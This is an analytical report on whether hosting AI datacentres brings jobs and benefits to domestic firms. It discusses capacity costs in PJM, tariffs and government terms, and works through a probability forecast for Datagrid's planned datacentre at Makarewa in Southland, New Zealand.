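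Most of that money goes to companies that own existing power stations, and so far it has brought little new supply. The July 2026 auction cleared at the maximum price the federal regulator allows and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what reliability requires (PJM, 2026). Only 525 megawatts of the total came from new or upgraded power stations, Power Magazine reported. The magazine also noted that the auction's $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own power stations or have contracts that fix their price.

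Customers are also paying for datacentres that may never exist, so an announced datacentre can raise bills years before it employs anyone. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to datacentres, according to BTW Media. For the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to datacentres was for ones not yet built. Utilities have since cut their forecasts. PJM had planned an extra purchase of 6,800 megawatts, and analysts now think it could be as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to postpone its next auction until it removes datacentres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

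In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM's own model rather than datacentres, arguing that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on datacentres. Their argument is compatible with the monitor's, because a badly designed auction makes any new demand more expensive. The jump in costs came too late to affect the state-level study that found datacentres had lowered prices.

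The increase can reach other employers too. Utility Dive quotes an energy company's estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028. The extra $768,000 a year is roughly the cost of employing ten workers. A forecast that counts a datacentre's jobs but omits the effect of higher electricity charges on factories is again counting gross jobs, not net jobs. New Zealand has no capacity auction, but a large new customer could similarly push up its wholesale electricity price until someone built more power stations.

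Ohio has a rule that deals with part of the problem. In July 2025 its utilities commission ordered AEP Ohio, the power company that serves Columbus, to charge new datacentres above 25 megawatts for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A datacentre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. Once developers had to commit money, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

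The Ohio tariff protects other customers from paying for unused lines, but it doesn't stop a datacentre from raising the price of capacity. To prevent that, PJM's monitor wants new datacentres to bring their own generation or buy it through separate 15-year contracts, which resembles Ireland's new rule. The federal regulator approved PJM's own plan only in part, because of concerns about who would pay (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

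### Computing on home soil

Most domestic users don't need a datacentre in their own country. Dowell points out that New Zealand's public agencies ran contact tracing and small business loans on Amazon's cloud years before Amazon opened a region in Auckland. A local datacentre reduces delays and lets agencies comply with rules that require data to stay in the country. It doesn't make computing cheaper unless a contract requires it, because the owner can sell time on the same machines to customers anywhere.

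The security benefit of hosting a datacentre is smaller when the owner is foreign. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that Amazon holds on servers in New Zealand, according to the Equal Justice Project's *Clouded Judgement?*. The Australian company Macquarie Technology told a government inquiry that physical location alone "does not guarantee sovereign control", as The Queenslander's *Tech companies fight to convince Aussies of benefits* (2026) reported. Macquarie benefits from this argument because it sells locally owned computing, but the legal point is sound. A local datacentre still helps if an undersea cable breaks, and the host government can enforce its own laws on the building.

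India is a clearer example of a country setting aside capacity for domestic users. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to more than 38,000 graphics processors in Indian datacentres and offered them to start-ups and researchers at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar. It allotted 4,096 of them to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, which used them to train language models that it released in early 2026. The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 processors, for British researchers. Both programmes reached domestic users because the state paid for the computing, and neither depended on hosting a foreign company's campus.

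American companies have mostly offered help of other kinds. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed giving public universities "meaningful amounts" of computing, but has not said how much. Microsoft helped to open an AI laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, which had helped several dozen Wisconsin companies by late 2025. These companies used advice from engineers, which Microsoft could have provided in a state without a datacentre.

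Even a small share of a large campus would be a lot of computing for a small country. One per cent of BCG's gigawatt is ten megawatts, enough to run about 5,000 modern processors. Renting them all year at US$2.50 an hour each would cost about US$110 million. A developer asked to give that away would treat it as a tax and might reduce its investment or ask for something in return. The government could instead take cash and buy computing wherever it is cheapest, which is probably better unless domestic users have reasons to keep their data at home.

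### Which domestic firms win the work

Local firms win most of the construction work, along with contracts for land, power and maintenance, while foreign suppliers provide the chips and much of the cooling and electrical equipment. The Irish builders who now export their services are the best example of firms that became more valuable through this work. They still build datacentres for other companies and show little sign of having moved into software.

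The nearest thing to a counterexample is Firmus, an Australian company that started with cooling technology for computers and now builds AI datacentres. The Queenslander reported in October that Firmus was about to list on the stock exchange with a value of about A$44 billion. Firmus has moved much further up the supply chain than a construction company, but it still provides infrastructure to AI companies. It developed its own technology, so its growth doesn't show that hosting a foreign campus would produce a similar firm.

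Domestic software firms may even end up worse off, because the owners of the cloud platforms they pay to use can enter their markets, as Dowell notes. Forecasters should treat gains for domestic construction, land and power firms as likely, but should predict new software or AI companies only with separate evidence.

### Terms that governments attach

Australia's federal government published a list of expectations for datacentre developers in March 2026. It asks them to support new renewable power, pay for their own grid connections, use water carefully, train local workers and offer computing to Australian start-ups and researchers on favourable terms. Companies that comply can expect priority for their applications. The expectations are not legally binding, so these contributions belong in a forecast only once a company has promised an amount.

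Britain's AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in 2025, are mainly an offer to developers. A zone must have at least 500 megawatts of power available by 2030, and in return it gets faster planning decisions and grid connections. From 2027, datacentres in the Scottish zones are due to get up to £24 off each megawatt-hour. A 500-megawatt datacentre running at three-quarters of its capacity could save up to about £79 million a year. By comparison, the government promised each zone £5 million for local skills and AI adoption. The discount has a reasonable purpose, because Scotland often has more wind power than the grid can carry south. Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026) reports that the government more recently released a Data Centre Covenant, with obligations for strategic datacentres and five goals that it only encourages other sites to meet.

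Hubbard's briefing lists community funds of $25 million to $143 million that American localities have negotiated. Byron, a town in New York with fewer than 3,000 people, secured about $25 million over 20 years, which is more than $400 per resident each year. New Jersey offers AI companies up to $250 million in tradeable tax credits if they invest a similar amount in the state's universities, start-ups or incubators. Goetzel and colleagues suggest going further, with an endowment that holds part of a datacentre's equity for local residents. New Zealand already has a small example of public equity, since the 51% state-owned power company Meridian has bought a stake in the Datagrid project near Invercargill.

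Each term changes a different part of a forecast:

| Term | What it changes | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment for reserved power | Chance that an announced project is real; cost of unused lines | Requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half |
| Own generation or a long contract for it | Electricity prices for other customers | Little or no rise, if the new plant opens before the datacentre does |
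| Tax on electricity use | Government revenue | About US$9.6 million a year per 100 megawatts at Virginia's rate |
| Equity in the local company | Share of profit that stays in the country | Limited to profit the local company reports |
| Reserved computing | Gains to domestic firms and universities | Market price of the hours they use, so nothing for idle machines |
| Community fund | Local revenue | The agreed sum |
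| Training places | Workers taken from other employers | Fewer, if training starts years before construction |

Recent Australian figures give mixed support to developers' frequent warning that strict terms will drive them away. Sydney's pipeline of planned datacentres shrank by 3.6 gigawatts in six months, which the industry body Data Centres Australia blames on power shortages, uncertain approvals and recent policies. But Melbourne's pipeline grew by 1.7 gigawatts, even though Victoria no longer allows datacentres in residential areas. Developers may mind clear restrictions less than uncertainty about when they will get a decision.

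Secret terms are also hard to forecast. In a 2025 survey that Hubbard cites, 25 of 31 local officials in Virginia had signed nondisclosure agreements about datacentre projects. Microsoft stopped asking local governments for such agreements in March 2026, and at least ten states have bills to restrict them. Pima County in Arizona now requires 90 days' public notice before its supervisors vote on anything they negotiated under a nondisclosure agreement.

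## Making the forecast: which record applies, and a worked example

Choosing which past cases to compare a project with can change a forecast more than any later calculation. The possible comparisons are the foreign-investment hubs of Ireland and Singapore, planned districts such as Hsinchu and Skolkovo, cluster programmes, and earlier datacentres.

### Which past cases resemble a datacentre

| Reference class | Workers per dollar invested | Owners | What ties them to the place | Cases with usable evidence |
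|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment hubs | Many, in offices and factories | Foreign multinationals | Tax, market access, skilled staff | 2, known because they succeeded |
| Planned districts | Many, if tenants come | Mixed, often with state backing | Nearness to other firms and researchers | 7, hand-picked |
| Cluster programmes | Many | Mostly small and medium firms already there | Existing skills and suppliers | 16 programmes in one review, some with comparison groups |
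| Earlier datacentres | Very few | Cloud companies and specialist landlords | Power, land, fibre | About 1,500 American sites and 52 cancelled projects |

Earlier datacentres are the best guide to jobs at AI datacentres, because they share the features that determine how many people a site employs and provide by far the most cases. They are a poorer guide to the effects on domestic firms, since few studies recorded who owned the businesses that opened nearby.

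Planned districts are more useful for forecasting new firms, because their backers wanted to create them and someone usually counted them. Cluster programmes are useful for forecasting spillovers and the effects of a policy, because some evaluators studied firms outside the programme. Ireland and Singapore can help forecast projects in which a multinational brings engineers and a regional headquarters, but they are of very little use for a datacentre built without either.

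### Does AI make the record obsolete?

Some supporters of hosting would reject all four classes because no earlier industry grew like AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. No technopolis or science park ever had that much investment to compete for.

Forecasters who relied on past trends have also done badly. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey from December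 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A forecaster who applies a 1990s base rate to an AI datacentre could make the same mistake.

Faster AI progress makes computing more valuable, but the host may not capture that value. A datacentre's owner can sell its output for ten times as much next year and still employ the same technicians and pay the same price for power. Better AI might even reduce the number of people a datacentre needs. The forecasts that Todd found too low were about what AI can do and how much its makers earn. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

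The argument that AI is different should carry substantial weight in forecasting whether a company builds a datacentre, because that depends on demand for computing. In the forecast below, it adds ten percentage points. It should carry a little weight in forecasting whether domestic AI firms follow, since those firms may need far more computing than older software companies did, and almost none in forecasting how many people will work at the datacentre. The spending could also fall. Some of the $3 trillion is for leases of up to 30 years, and a company that stops needing more computing will probably cancel its least advanced projects first.

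### The project at Makarewa

Datagrid, founded by Rémi Galasso and Malcolm Dick, wants to build an AI datacentre at Makarewa, just north of Invercargill. The project makes a good test because its outcome is still open and the promises have already changed several times. The Otago Daily Times' *800 would be needed to construct Southland data centre* covered the original plan in 2020. *Datagrid takes their carbon neutral vision south*, from the government's trade promotion agency, NZTE, described a larger one. This year's figures come from Newstalk ZB's *'Not a trivial amount'* and 1News' *Southland community has questions about $3.5b AI data centre* (both 2026).

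| Version | Cost | Size | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (Otago Daily Times) | NZ$700 million | 60 MW | About 800, for up to 18 months | Not given |
| Later plan (NZTE) | NZ$1 billion | Up to 150 MW | Up to 700 | At least 25 |
| March 2026 (Newstalk ZB) | NZ$3 billion | 280 MW | About 1,200 | About 50 |
| July 2026 (1News) | NZ$3.5 billion | 280 MW | 1,200 | 80 |

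The cost has risen fivefold since 2020, while the number of construction jobs has risen by half. An investment of NZ$3.5 billion for 80 permanent jobs is about NZ$44 million per job, well above the NZ$21–29 million that BCG's national figures imply.

The forecast here uses 240 megawatts because Environment Southland's *Resource consent decision APP-20202550* (2026) allows Datagrid up to that much for the computers. The 280 megawatts in the table is Gee's figure for the site's consumption, from *Who gains from Southland's massive new AI data centre?*, and Mitchell put the project at 300 megawatts in November. According to MBIE's *Meeting with representatives from Datagrid New Zealand Limited, 5 June 2025* (2025), the company eventually wants a gigawatt.

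### Will it open?

A datacentre that never opens has no permanent staff, so the forecast starts with the chance that this one will open. Datagrid expects to open it in 2028. A forecast closing date of 31 December 2031 allows for three years of delay.

The available base rates differ widely. In Ohio, about 43% of the requested capacity remained once developers had to commit money. In New Zealand, BCG reports that 11 of the 30 datacentre developers who had approached Transpower, the national grid company, had reached the assessment or design stage. By contrast, Brookings found about 1,500 American datacentres and only 52 cancelled projects, but its count of cancellations leaves out projects that companies dropped quietly. Cancellations have become more common. BCG cites two in the United States in 2023, 25 in 2025 and 20 in the first three months of 2026.

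Datagrid has got further than a typical applicant. It has its resource consents, and *Datagrid resource consent conditions not to be reviewed, independent commissioner decides* (Otago Daily Times) reported that the conditions will stand. *Datagrid secures Transpower gear for Southland AI site* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to buy four large transformers in advance for a substation due to start up in late 2027. Contractors have begun the first site works. Two power companies, Mercury and Meridian, have bought stakes of about 12% and 11%. Each has also signed an option to supply 140 megawatts, together enough for the 280 megawatts the site would use.

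But Datagrid hasn't made its final investment decision or named a customer. The two power companies together paid a little over NZ$100 million, about 3% of the cost. In 2020 Galasso expected construction to start before the end of 2021, but site works began almost five years later. A 2020 agreement in principle with Meridian for 100 megawatts never became a contract, and by 2023 Meridian had concerns about the project. Residents are uneasy too, and hundreds came to a meeting in Invercargill in July, which Datagrid did not attend.

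Before any allowance for AI demand, this evidence supports a chance of about 55% that the datacentre opens by the end of 2031. Adding the ten points for AI demand gives 65%, with a reasonable range of 45% to 80%. Datagrid plans six data halls and could build them in stages, so the datacentre might open at a small scale. The 65% therefore consists of a 50% chance that it opens with at least half of the 240 megawatts and a 15% chance that it opens with less.

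### Jobs if it opens

The announced figure of 80 permanent jobs may be too low. BCG's ratio of one job per megawatt gives 240 jobs at the consented size, but it includes contractors such as security guards. In Virginia, about half the people who work full-time inside datacentres are contractors, so the site might have 160 people if Datagrid's 80 are all its own employees, or 80 if that figure already includes contractors. The central case uses the midpoint, 120, and the low case uses March's figure of 50.

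This is unusual, since most announced numbers in the record were too high. It means a delivery ratio above 100% would show only that the count included people Datagrid had left out, not that the company had beaten its promise.

The construction figure is more likely to be too high. BCG expects a gigawatt of datacentres to need about 2,000 construction workers at the peak, or two per megawatt, which would give 480 at Makarewa. Its better-known ratio of three to four per megawatt also counts people building power stations and laying fibre. MBIE officials expect 1,500. Malaysia's trade ministry uses a ratio that would give 1,900 to 2,900, but builders in Malaysia probably use more labour for the same work. The central case is 900, slightly above the midpoint between BCG's 480 and the company's 1,200, because a single site has a sharper peak than three sites at different stages. Prefabrication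 could reduce the number. The University of Otago, a planned customer, described an earlier design with up to ten factory-built modules, delivered complete.

| If the datacentre opens at full size | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on site permanently | 50 | 120 | 240 |
| Delivery ratio against the 80 announced | 63% | 150% | 300% |
| Local multiplier, including the original job | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
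| Share taken from Southland employers who can't replace them | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Net permanent jobs in Southland | 40 | 150 | 380 |
| Construction workers at the peak | 480 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Delivery ratio against the 1,200 announced | 40% | 75% | 125% |
| Share taken from New Zealand employers who can't replace them | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Net construction jobs in New Zealand at the peak | 140 | 450 | 1,050 |

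The permanent figure is the number of people on site times the difference between the multiplier and the share taken from other employers. In the central case that is 120 × (1.5 − 0.25) = 150. Reducing the final total by that share instead would cut the café and plumbing jobs for a loss that the multiplier already includes. The construction figures have no multiplier because the crews will soon leave, and they cover the whole country because the workers will come from all over it.

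Nobody has measured the shares taken from other employers, so these are judgements. BCG gives some reasons for the high shares in construction. Electrical and mechanical trades make up about 60% of the work on a datacentre, and New Zealand's shortages are worst in those trades. Civil trades such as concreting make up about a fifth, and BCG thinks a project can hire about 80% of those workers locally. The construction shares also depend on timing. If Datagrid finishes in 2028, it will need its electricians before the national peak that BCG expects in 2029, but a year's delay would put it in the middle of that peak.

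The inputs are unlikely to all be at their low values or all at their high values at once, so a fair range for net permanent jobs is 60 to 250 if the datacentre opens at full size. With a 50% chance of 150 jobs from a full-size opening, a 15% chance of perhaps 75 jobs from a smaller one, and a 35% chance of no opening, the average is about 85 jobs. That average is useful for comparing projects, but it isn't a likely outcome. By the end of 2031 Southland will probably have either no permanent jobs from the datacentre or more than 100.

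The county estimate is a check on the central case. Brookings found 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical American host county, counting only data processing and telecoms, so the closest equivalent here is the 120 people on site. That is near the bottom of the range.

Some evidence points to a low result. Datagrid calls its project hyperscale, but renting space to outside customers would make it a colocation datacentre, and Brookings found gains in telecoms employment only in counties with hyperscale sites. Southland also resembles the non-metropolitan counties where Yue and Zeng found negligible gains in total employment. But at 240 megawatts, the project is much larger than most of the American sites, and larger sites need more technicians. The county estimate also covers the first decade, including any datacentres built later. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent proof.

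### What public support caused

None of these figures measures how many of the jobs exist because of government policy. The share that do, called the but-for share, was 2% to 25% in Bartik's review of American incentives. For 150 jobs, that would be 3 to 38.

Even that may be generous, because the public record shows little support specific to Datagrid. The project did not get onto the government's fast-track list. MBIE's briefing mentions that the company might ask for introductions to agencies that could become customers. New Zealand lets investors deduct 20% of new capital spending from taxable profit immediately, but that isn't specific to Datagrid. Invest New Zealand can't have attracted the project, since Datagrid announced its plan in 2020 and the Prime Minister announced the agency in 2025.

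Permission to build is a harder case. MBIE's officials believed that protections for highly productive soil prevented development at the site, and the rule change ministers were then proposing covered a poorer class of land. The councils granted consent less than a year later. No datacentre can open without consent, so in that sense the but-for share is 100%. But a dairy factory can also get consent, so consent isn't evidence that a hub strategy works.

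AI forecasting systems may be least helpful for judging whether Datagrid would have come without public support. This is a conditional question, which asks how one event would change the chance of another, and nobody will ever observe the answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Whether the datacentre opens by 2031 is an ordinary question, so a ministry could put it to several of these systems at little cost.

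### Domestic firms and spillovers

"Boost the local technology sector" can't be right or wrong, so a forecaster has to replace it with questions that have a date and a test. These five close on 31 December 2031.

1. Is the datacentre running? Yes, if its average demand in December 2031 is at least 10 megawatts, from the metered figures that the Electricity Authority publishes for each point where the national grid supplies power.
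2. Does a domestic software or AI firm depend on it? Yes, if at least one company that New Zealanders control, with 50 or more staff in the country, has publicly confirmed that it trains or runs its main product there.
3. Has a domestic builder learned to export? Yes, if a New Zealand-owned contractor that worked on the site has reported a datacentre contract overseas worth at least NZ$20 million.
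4. Has the cable arrived? Yes, if the planned undersea cable from Southland to Australia carries traffic for customers other than Datagrid.
5. Have other firms become more productive? Yes, if a published study with a comparison region finds a gain at Southland firms that never worked for the project.

The chance for question 1 is the 65% above. For the questions about firms and productivity, the hub tally offers a starting probability. Dividing successes by cases is risky with so few cases, because two successes out of two would give certainty. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, is to add one to the successes and two to the cases:

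probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no cases, the rule gives 50%, and it moves towards the observed rate as cases accumulate. It assumes that the new project is as likely to succeed as any other in its class. Two of the seven hubs succeeded overall, so the rule gives 3/9, or 33%. The scores for each return are more relevant to the questions here. Three of the six hubs with a usable record on domestic firms met their aim, so the rule gives 4/8, or 50%. Two of the five with a usable record on spillovers met theirs, which gives 3/7, or 43%.

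Those figures are far too high for Makarewa, because planners designed the hubs to grow firms, while Datagrid is designing a building to rent out. The adjustment is easiest using odds, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Dividing those odds by three because the project has no programme for domestic firms, and by two because its customers are likely to be overseas, gives 1 to 6, or about 14%. Both divisors are judgements, though the evidence for the second is fairly good. Dowell noted that Datagrid expects to sell mainly to foreign AI and cloud companies, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought Australia was likely to be the main market.

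Earlier datacentres could be the reference class instead. Irish-owned firms' share of technology jobs fell while datacentres multiplied around Dublin. Singapore's digital economy grew while the government was refusing new datacentres. Around American hyperscale sites, job adverts from software companies did not rise. None of the three cases suggests that software firms follow datacentres, so the rule gives 1/5, or 20%, compared with 50% from the hubs. This class already consists of datacentres, so dividing by three again would count the same fact twice. Dividing only by two for the overseas customers gives odds of 1 to 8, or 11%.

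The raw rates differ by 30 points and the adjusted rates by three, which suggests that the adjustments are sensible. The starting rate still depends on how the forecaster counts cases. Counting each of the 99 American hyperscale sites as a separate failure would give 1%, which is too low because a few places can grow even when average growth is zero.

With 12% as a compromise, and a 65% chance that there is a datacentre to depend on, the forecast for question 2 is 8%. The other questions work the same way:

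| Question | Starting rate | Starting rate from another class | If the datacentre opens | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running | 43% (Ohio) | 97% (American sites) | – | 65% | 45–80% |
| 2. Domestic software or AI firm | 50% (hubs) | 20% (datacentres) | 12% | 8% | 1–20% |
| 3. Builder that exports | 67% (Ireland alone) | 50% (hubs) | 15% | 10% | 2–25% |
| 4. Cable open to others | None | None | 85% | 55% | 35–75% |
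| 5. Productivity at other firms | 43% (hubs) | 50% (cluster programmes) | 15% | 10% | 2–25% |

The 67% for builders comes from one success in one case, Ireland, which is in the record because its builders succeeded. Those builders also had more than a decade of steady work at home. Datagrid offers one project, and its first contractor, Hey Construction, is a subsidiary of the French group Vinci, according to Telecompaper's *Horizontal works begin on Datagrid's AI data centre campus in New Zealand*.

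Changing the reference class makes little difference to the productivity forecast. Firms outside the programme gained in two of the four cluster cases (Argentina and Brazil, but not France or Germany), so the rule gives 50% instead of 43%. Size calls for a larger adjustment, because Hsinchu had thousands of engineers who could take their skills to another firm, while Makarewa might have 120 people. There is also a good chance that nobody will do the study, in which case the forecaster should leave the question unscored, because the lack of a study isn't evidence that firms didn't gain.

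The cable is the most likely spillover, and a forecast based only on hub records would have missed it. It would be the first international cable to land in the South Island, and MBIE says it could reduce delays between Australia and New Zealand by up to 35%. Everyone on the network would benefit from a spare route if an earthquake cut the cables in the north. Customers who buy faster service pay for it, so only part of the gain is a spillover. The forecast probability is high because the datacentre can't easily sell computing to Australia without the cable. MBIE expected the cable to be running in 2027, which now looks optimistic.

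Power companies are the domestic firms most likely to gain. Buying 280 megawatts all year would cost NZ$245 million to NZ$319 million at BCG's estimate of NZ$100 to NZ$130 per megawatt-hour. Gee reports Datagrid's estimate of "hundreds of millions" in annual exports, so a large part of its export revenue could go on electricity. Datagrid expects to add only about NZ$60 million a year to GDP, a figure that probably leaves out the power companies' income. The power companies' net gain would be smaller than their sales, because they could have sold some of that power to someone else.

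### Errors to look for

A forecaster who has reached this point should go back through the numbers. These errors are easy to make with this project:

- Using the wrong size. At one job per megawatt, the eventual gigawatt gives 1,000 permanent jobs, but Datagrid has consent for 240 megawatts.
- Counting something twice, such as cancellations (the table of jobs already assumes that the datacentre opens) or contractors (BCG's 240 already includes them).
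- Treating 1,200 construction jobs as 1,200 job-years. If they are a peak, the total depends on how long the crews stay, which Datagrid hasn't said.
- Choosing the reference class after seeing the answers. The 50% and the 20% are both defensible, so the forecaster should write down the choice, and the reason for it, first.
- Counting every good sign separately. The transformers, the site works and the power options all reflect the same belief that Datagrid will find a customer.
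- Giving a range that is too narrow. If every range in the table turns out to contain the truth, they may be too wide, but for most forecasters the opposite is more common.

A quick way to test the forecast is to raise the share of workers taken from other employers, as an opponent of the project probably would. Raising it from 25% to 50% reduces the central estimate from 150 to 120, which is unlikely to change anyone's mind. If it would reverse a decision, the decision depends on a number that nobody has measured.

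### Early evidence

The forecast should change long before 2031. The final investment decision matters most, because a company that has made one has usually found a customer and lenders. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Datagrid decides to go ahead by the end of 2027. If it does, the chance of opening by the end of 2031 might rise to 88%, and if it doesn't, the chance might fall to 30%. These have to average out to the current forecast, and they do, since 60% of 88% plus 40% of 30% is about 65%. If the numbers don't average out, the forecaster either expects better news than the current forecast implies or hasn't considered bad news.

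| What to watch | When | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Final investment decision | By the end of 2027 | Chance of opening: up to 88%, or down to 30% without one |
| A named customer with a long contract | Any time | Chance of opening, by almost as much |
| Substation starts up | Late 2027 | Chance of opening, slightly; a long delay matters more |
| Datagrid uses or drops its option on Meridian's power | July 2028 to January 2029 | Chance of opening: above 90%, or below 25% |
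| A contract to lay the cable | Before the datacentre opens | Question 4, and the chance of opening |
| Adverts for technicians | About a year before opening | The number of people on site |
| New training places in Southland | Two or more years before opening | The share taken from other employers |
| Computing that Datagrid reserves for New Zealand users | When it publishes its terms | Question 2, perhaps doubling it |

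Some news should have little effect on the forecast. A higher jobs figure is weak evidence, because Datagrid's figure rose from 50 to 80 in four months while the consented design stayed the same. The start of earthworks is also weak evidence, because they cost little compared with the datacentre. *Southland's big Datagrid bet* (Wright, 2026) reported in March that construction was due to start in June, but a delay of a few months in the first works is normal and should not change the forecast much either.

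Progress on the project's known obstacles is more informative. In Property Council New Zealand's *Datagrid Targets 2028 Opening for Southland Hyperscale Data Centre*, Datagrid's then chief executive called affordable green power the biggest barrier, and the article described an international connection as the missing link. The options from Mercury and Meridian have dealt with much of the power problem. The cable has permission to land, but a contract to lay it would be stronger evidence.

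The terms can also still change. Mitchell reported that Datagrid had committed to "good corporate citizen principles" without giving details. BCG finds that agreements with local communities typically commit 0.1% to 1% of a project's capital cost, which would be NZ$3.5 million to NZ$35 million here. The forecast of local revenue should include this money only if a signed agreement states the amount.

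### Scoring it when the date comes

The forecaster should publish the questions, tests and probabilities now, and name someone with no stake in the project to decide how each question turned out. Choosing in advance which promise to judge the result against also helps. Opening with 50 staff would meet 63% of the 80 jobs announced in July 2026 but double the 25 in the earlier plan, and Datagrid could truthfully quote either comparison. The July figure is the right one, because it was current when residents and investors were deciding what to think of the project.

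The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. At 65%, the forecast that the datacentre will open scores 0.12 if it does and 0.42 if it doesn't. Even if 65% is exactly right, the expected score is 0.23, so one project isn't enough to tell a good forecaster from one who always says 50%. MBIE could fix this by asking question 1 about all 11 projects that Transpower is assessing or designing connections for. That would also give New Zealand its own base rate, which it lacks.

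To count jobs, the person settling the forecast should ask Datagrid and its contractors how many people worked on site in an ordinary week of December 2031, counting part-time workers in proportion to their hours. They can then compare the total with the rival forecasts of 50 from March 2026, 80 from July, 120 from the central case and 240 from BCG's ratio. Whichever is closest deserves more weight in forecasting jobs at the next datacentre.

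The net figure of 150 jobs is impossible to count directly, and a comparison with similar regions might not detect so small a change. A sensible way to score the forecast would be to check whether the comparison's margin of error includes 150 and excludes the thousands of jobs that some supporters expect.

If nothing is running at the end of 2031, the forecast for question 1 has failed, even if Datagrid still hopes to build. The regional consent lapses on 11 March 2034 unless the company has used it, so a late opening remains possible. The forecaster should record a late opening separately and not change the original score. The record needs separate entries for whether the datacentre opened, whether it delivered the 80 jobs and whether public support brought it there. The last will probably have to stay marked as unknown.
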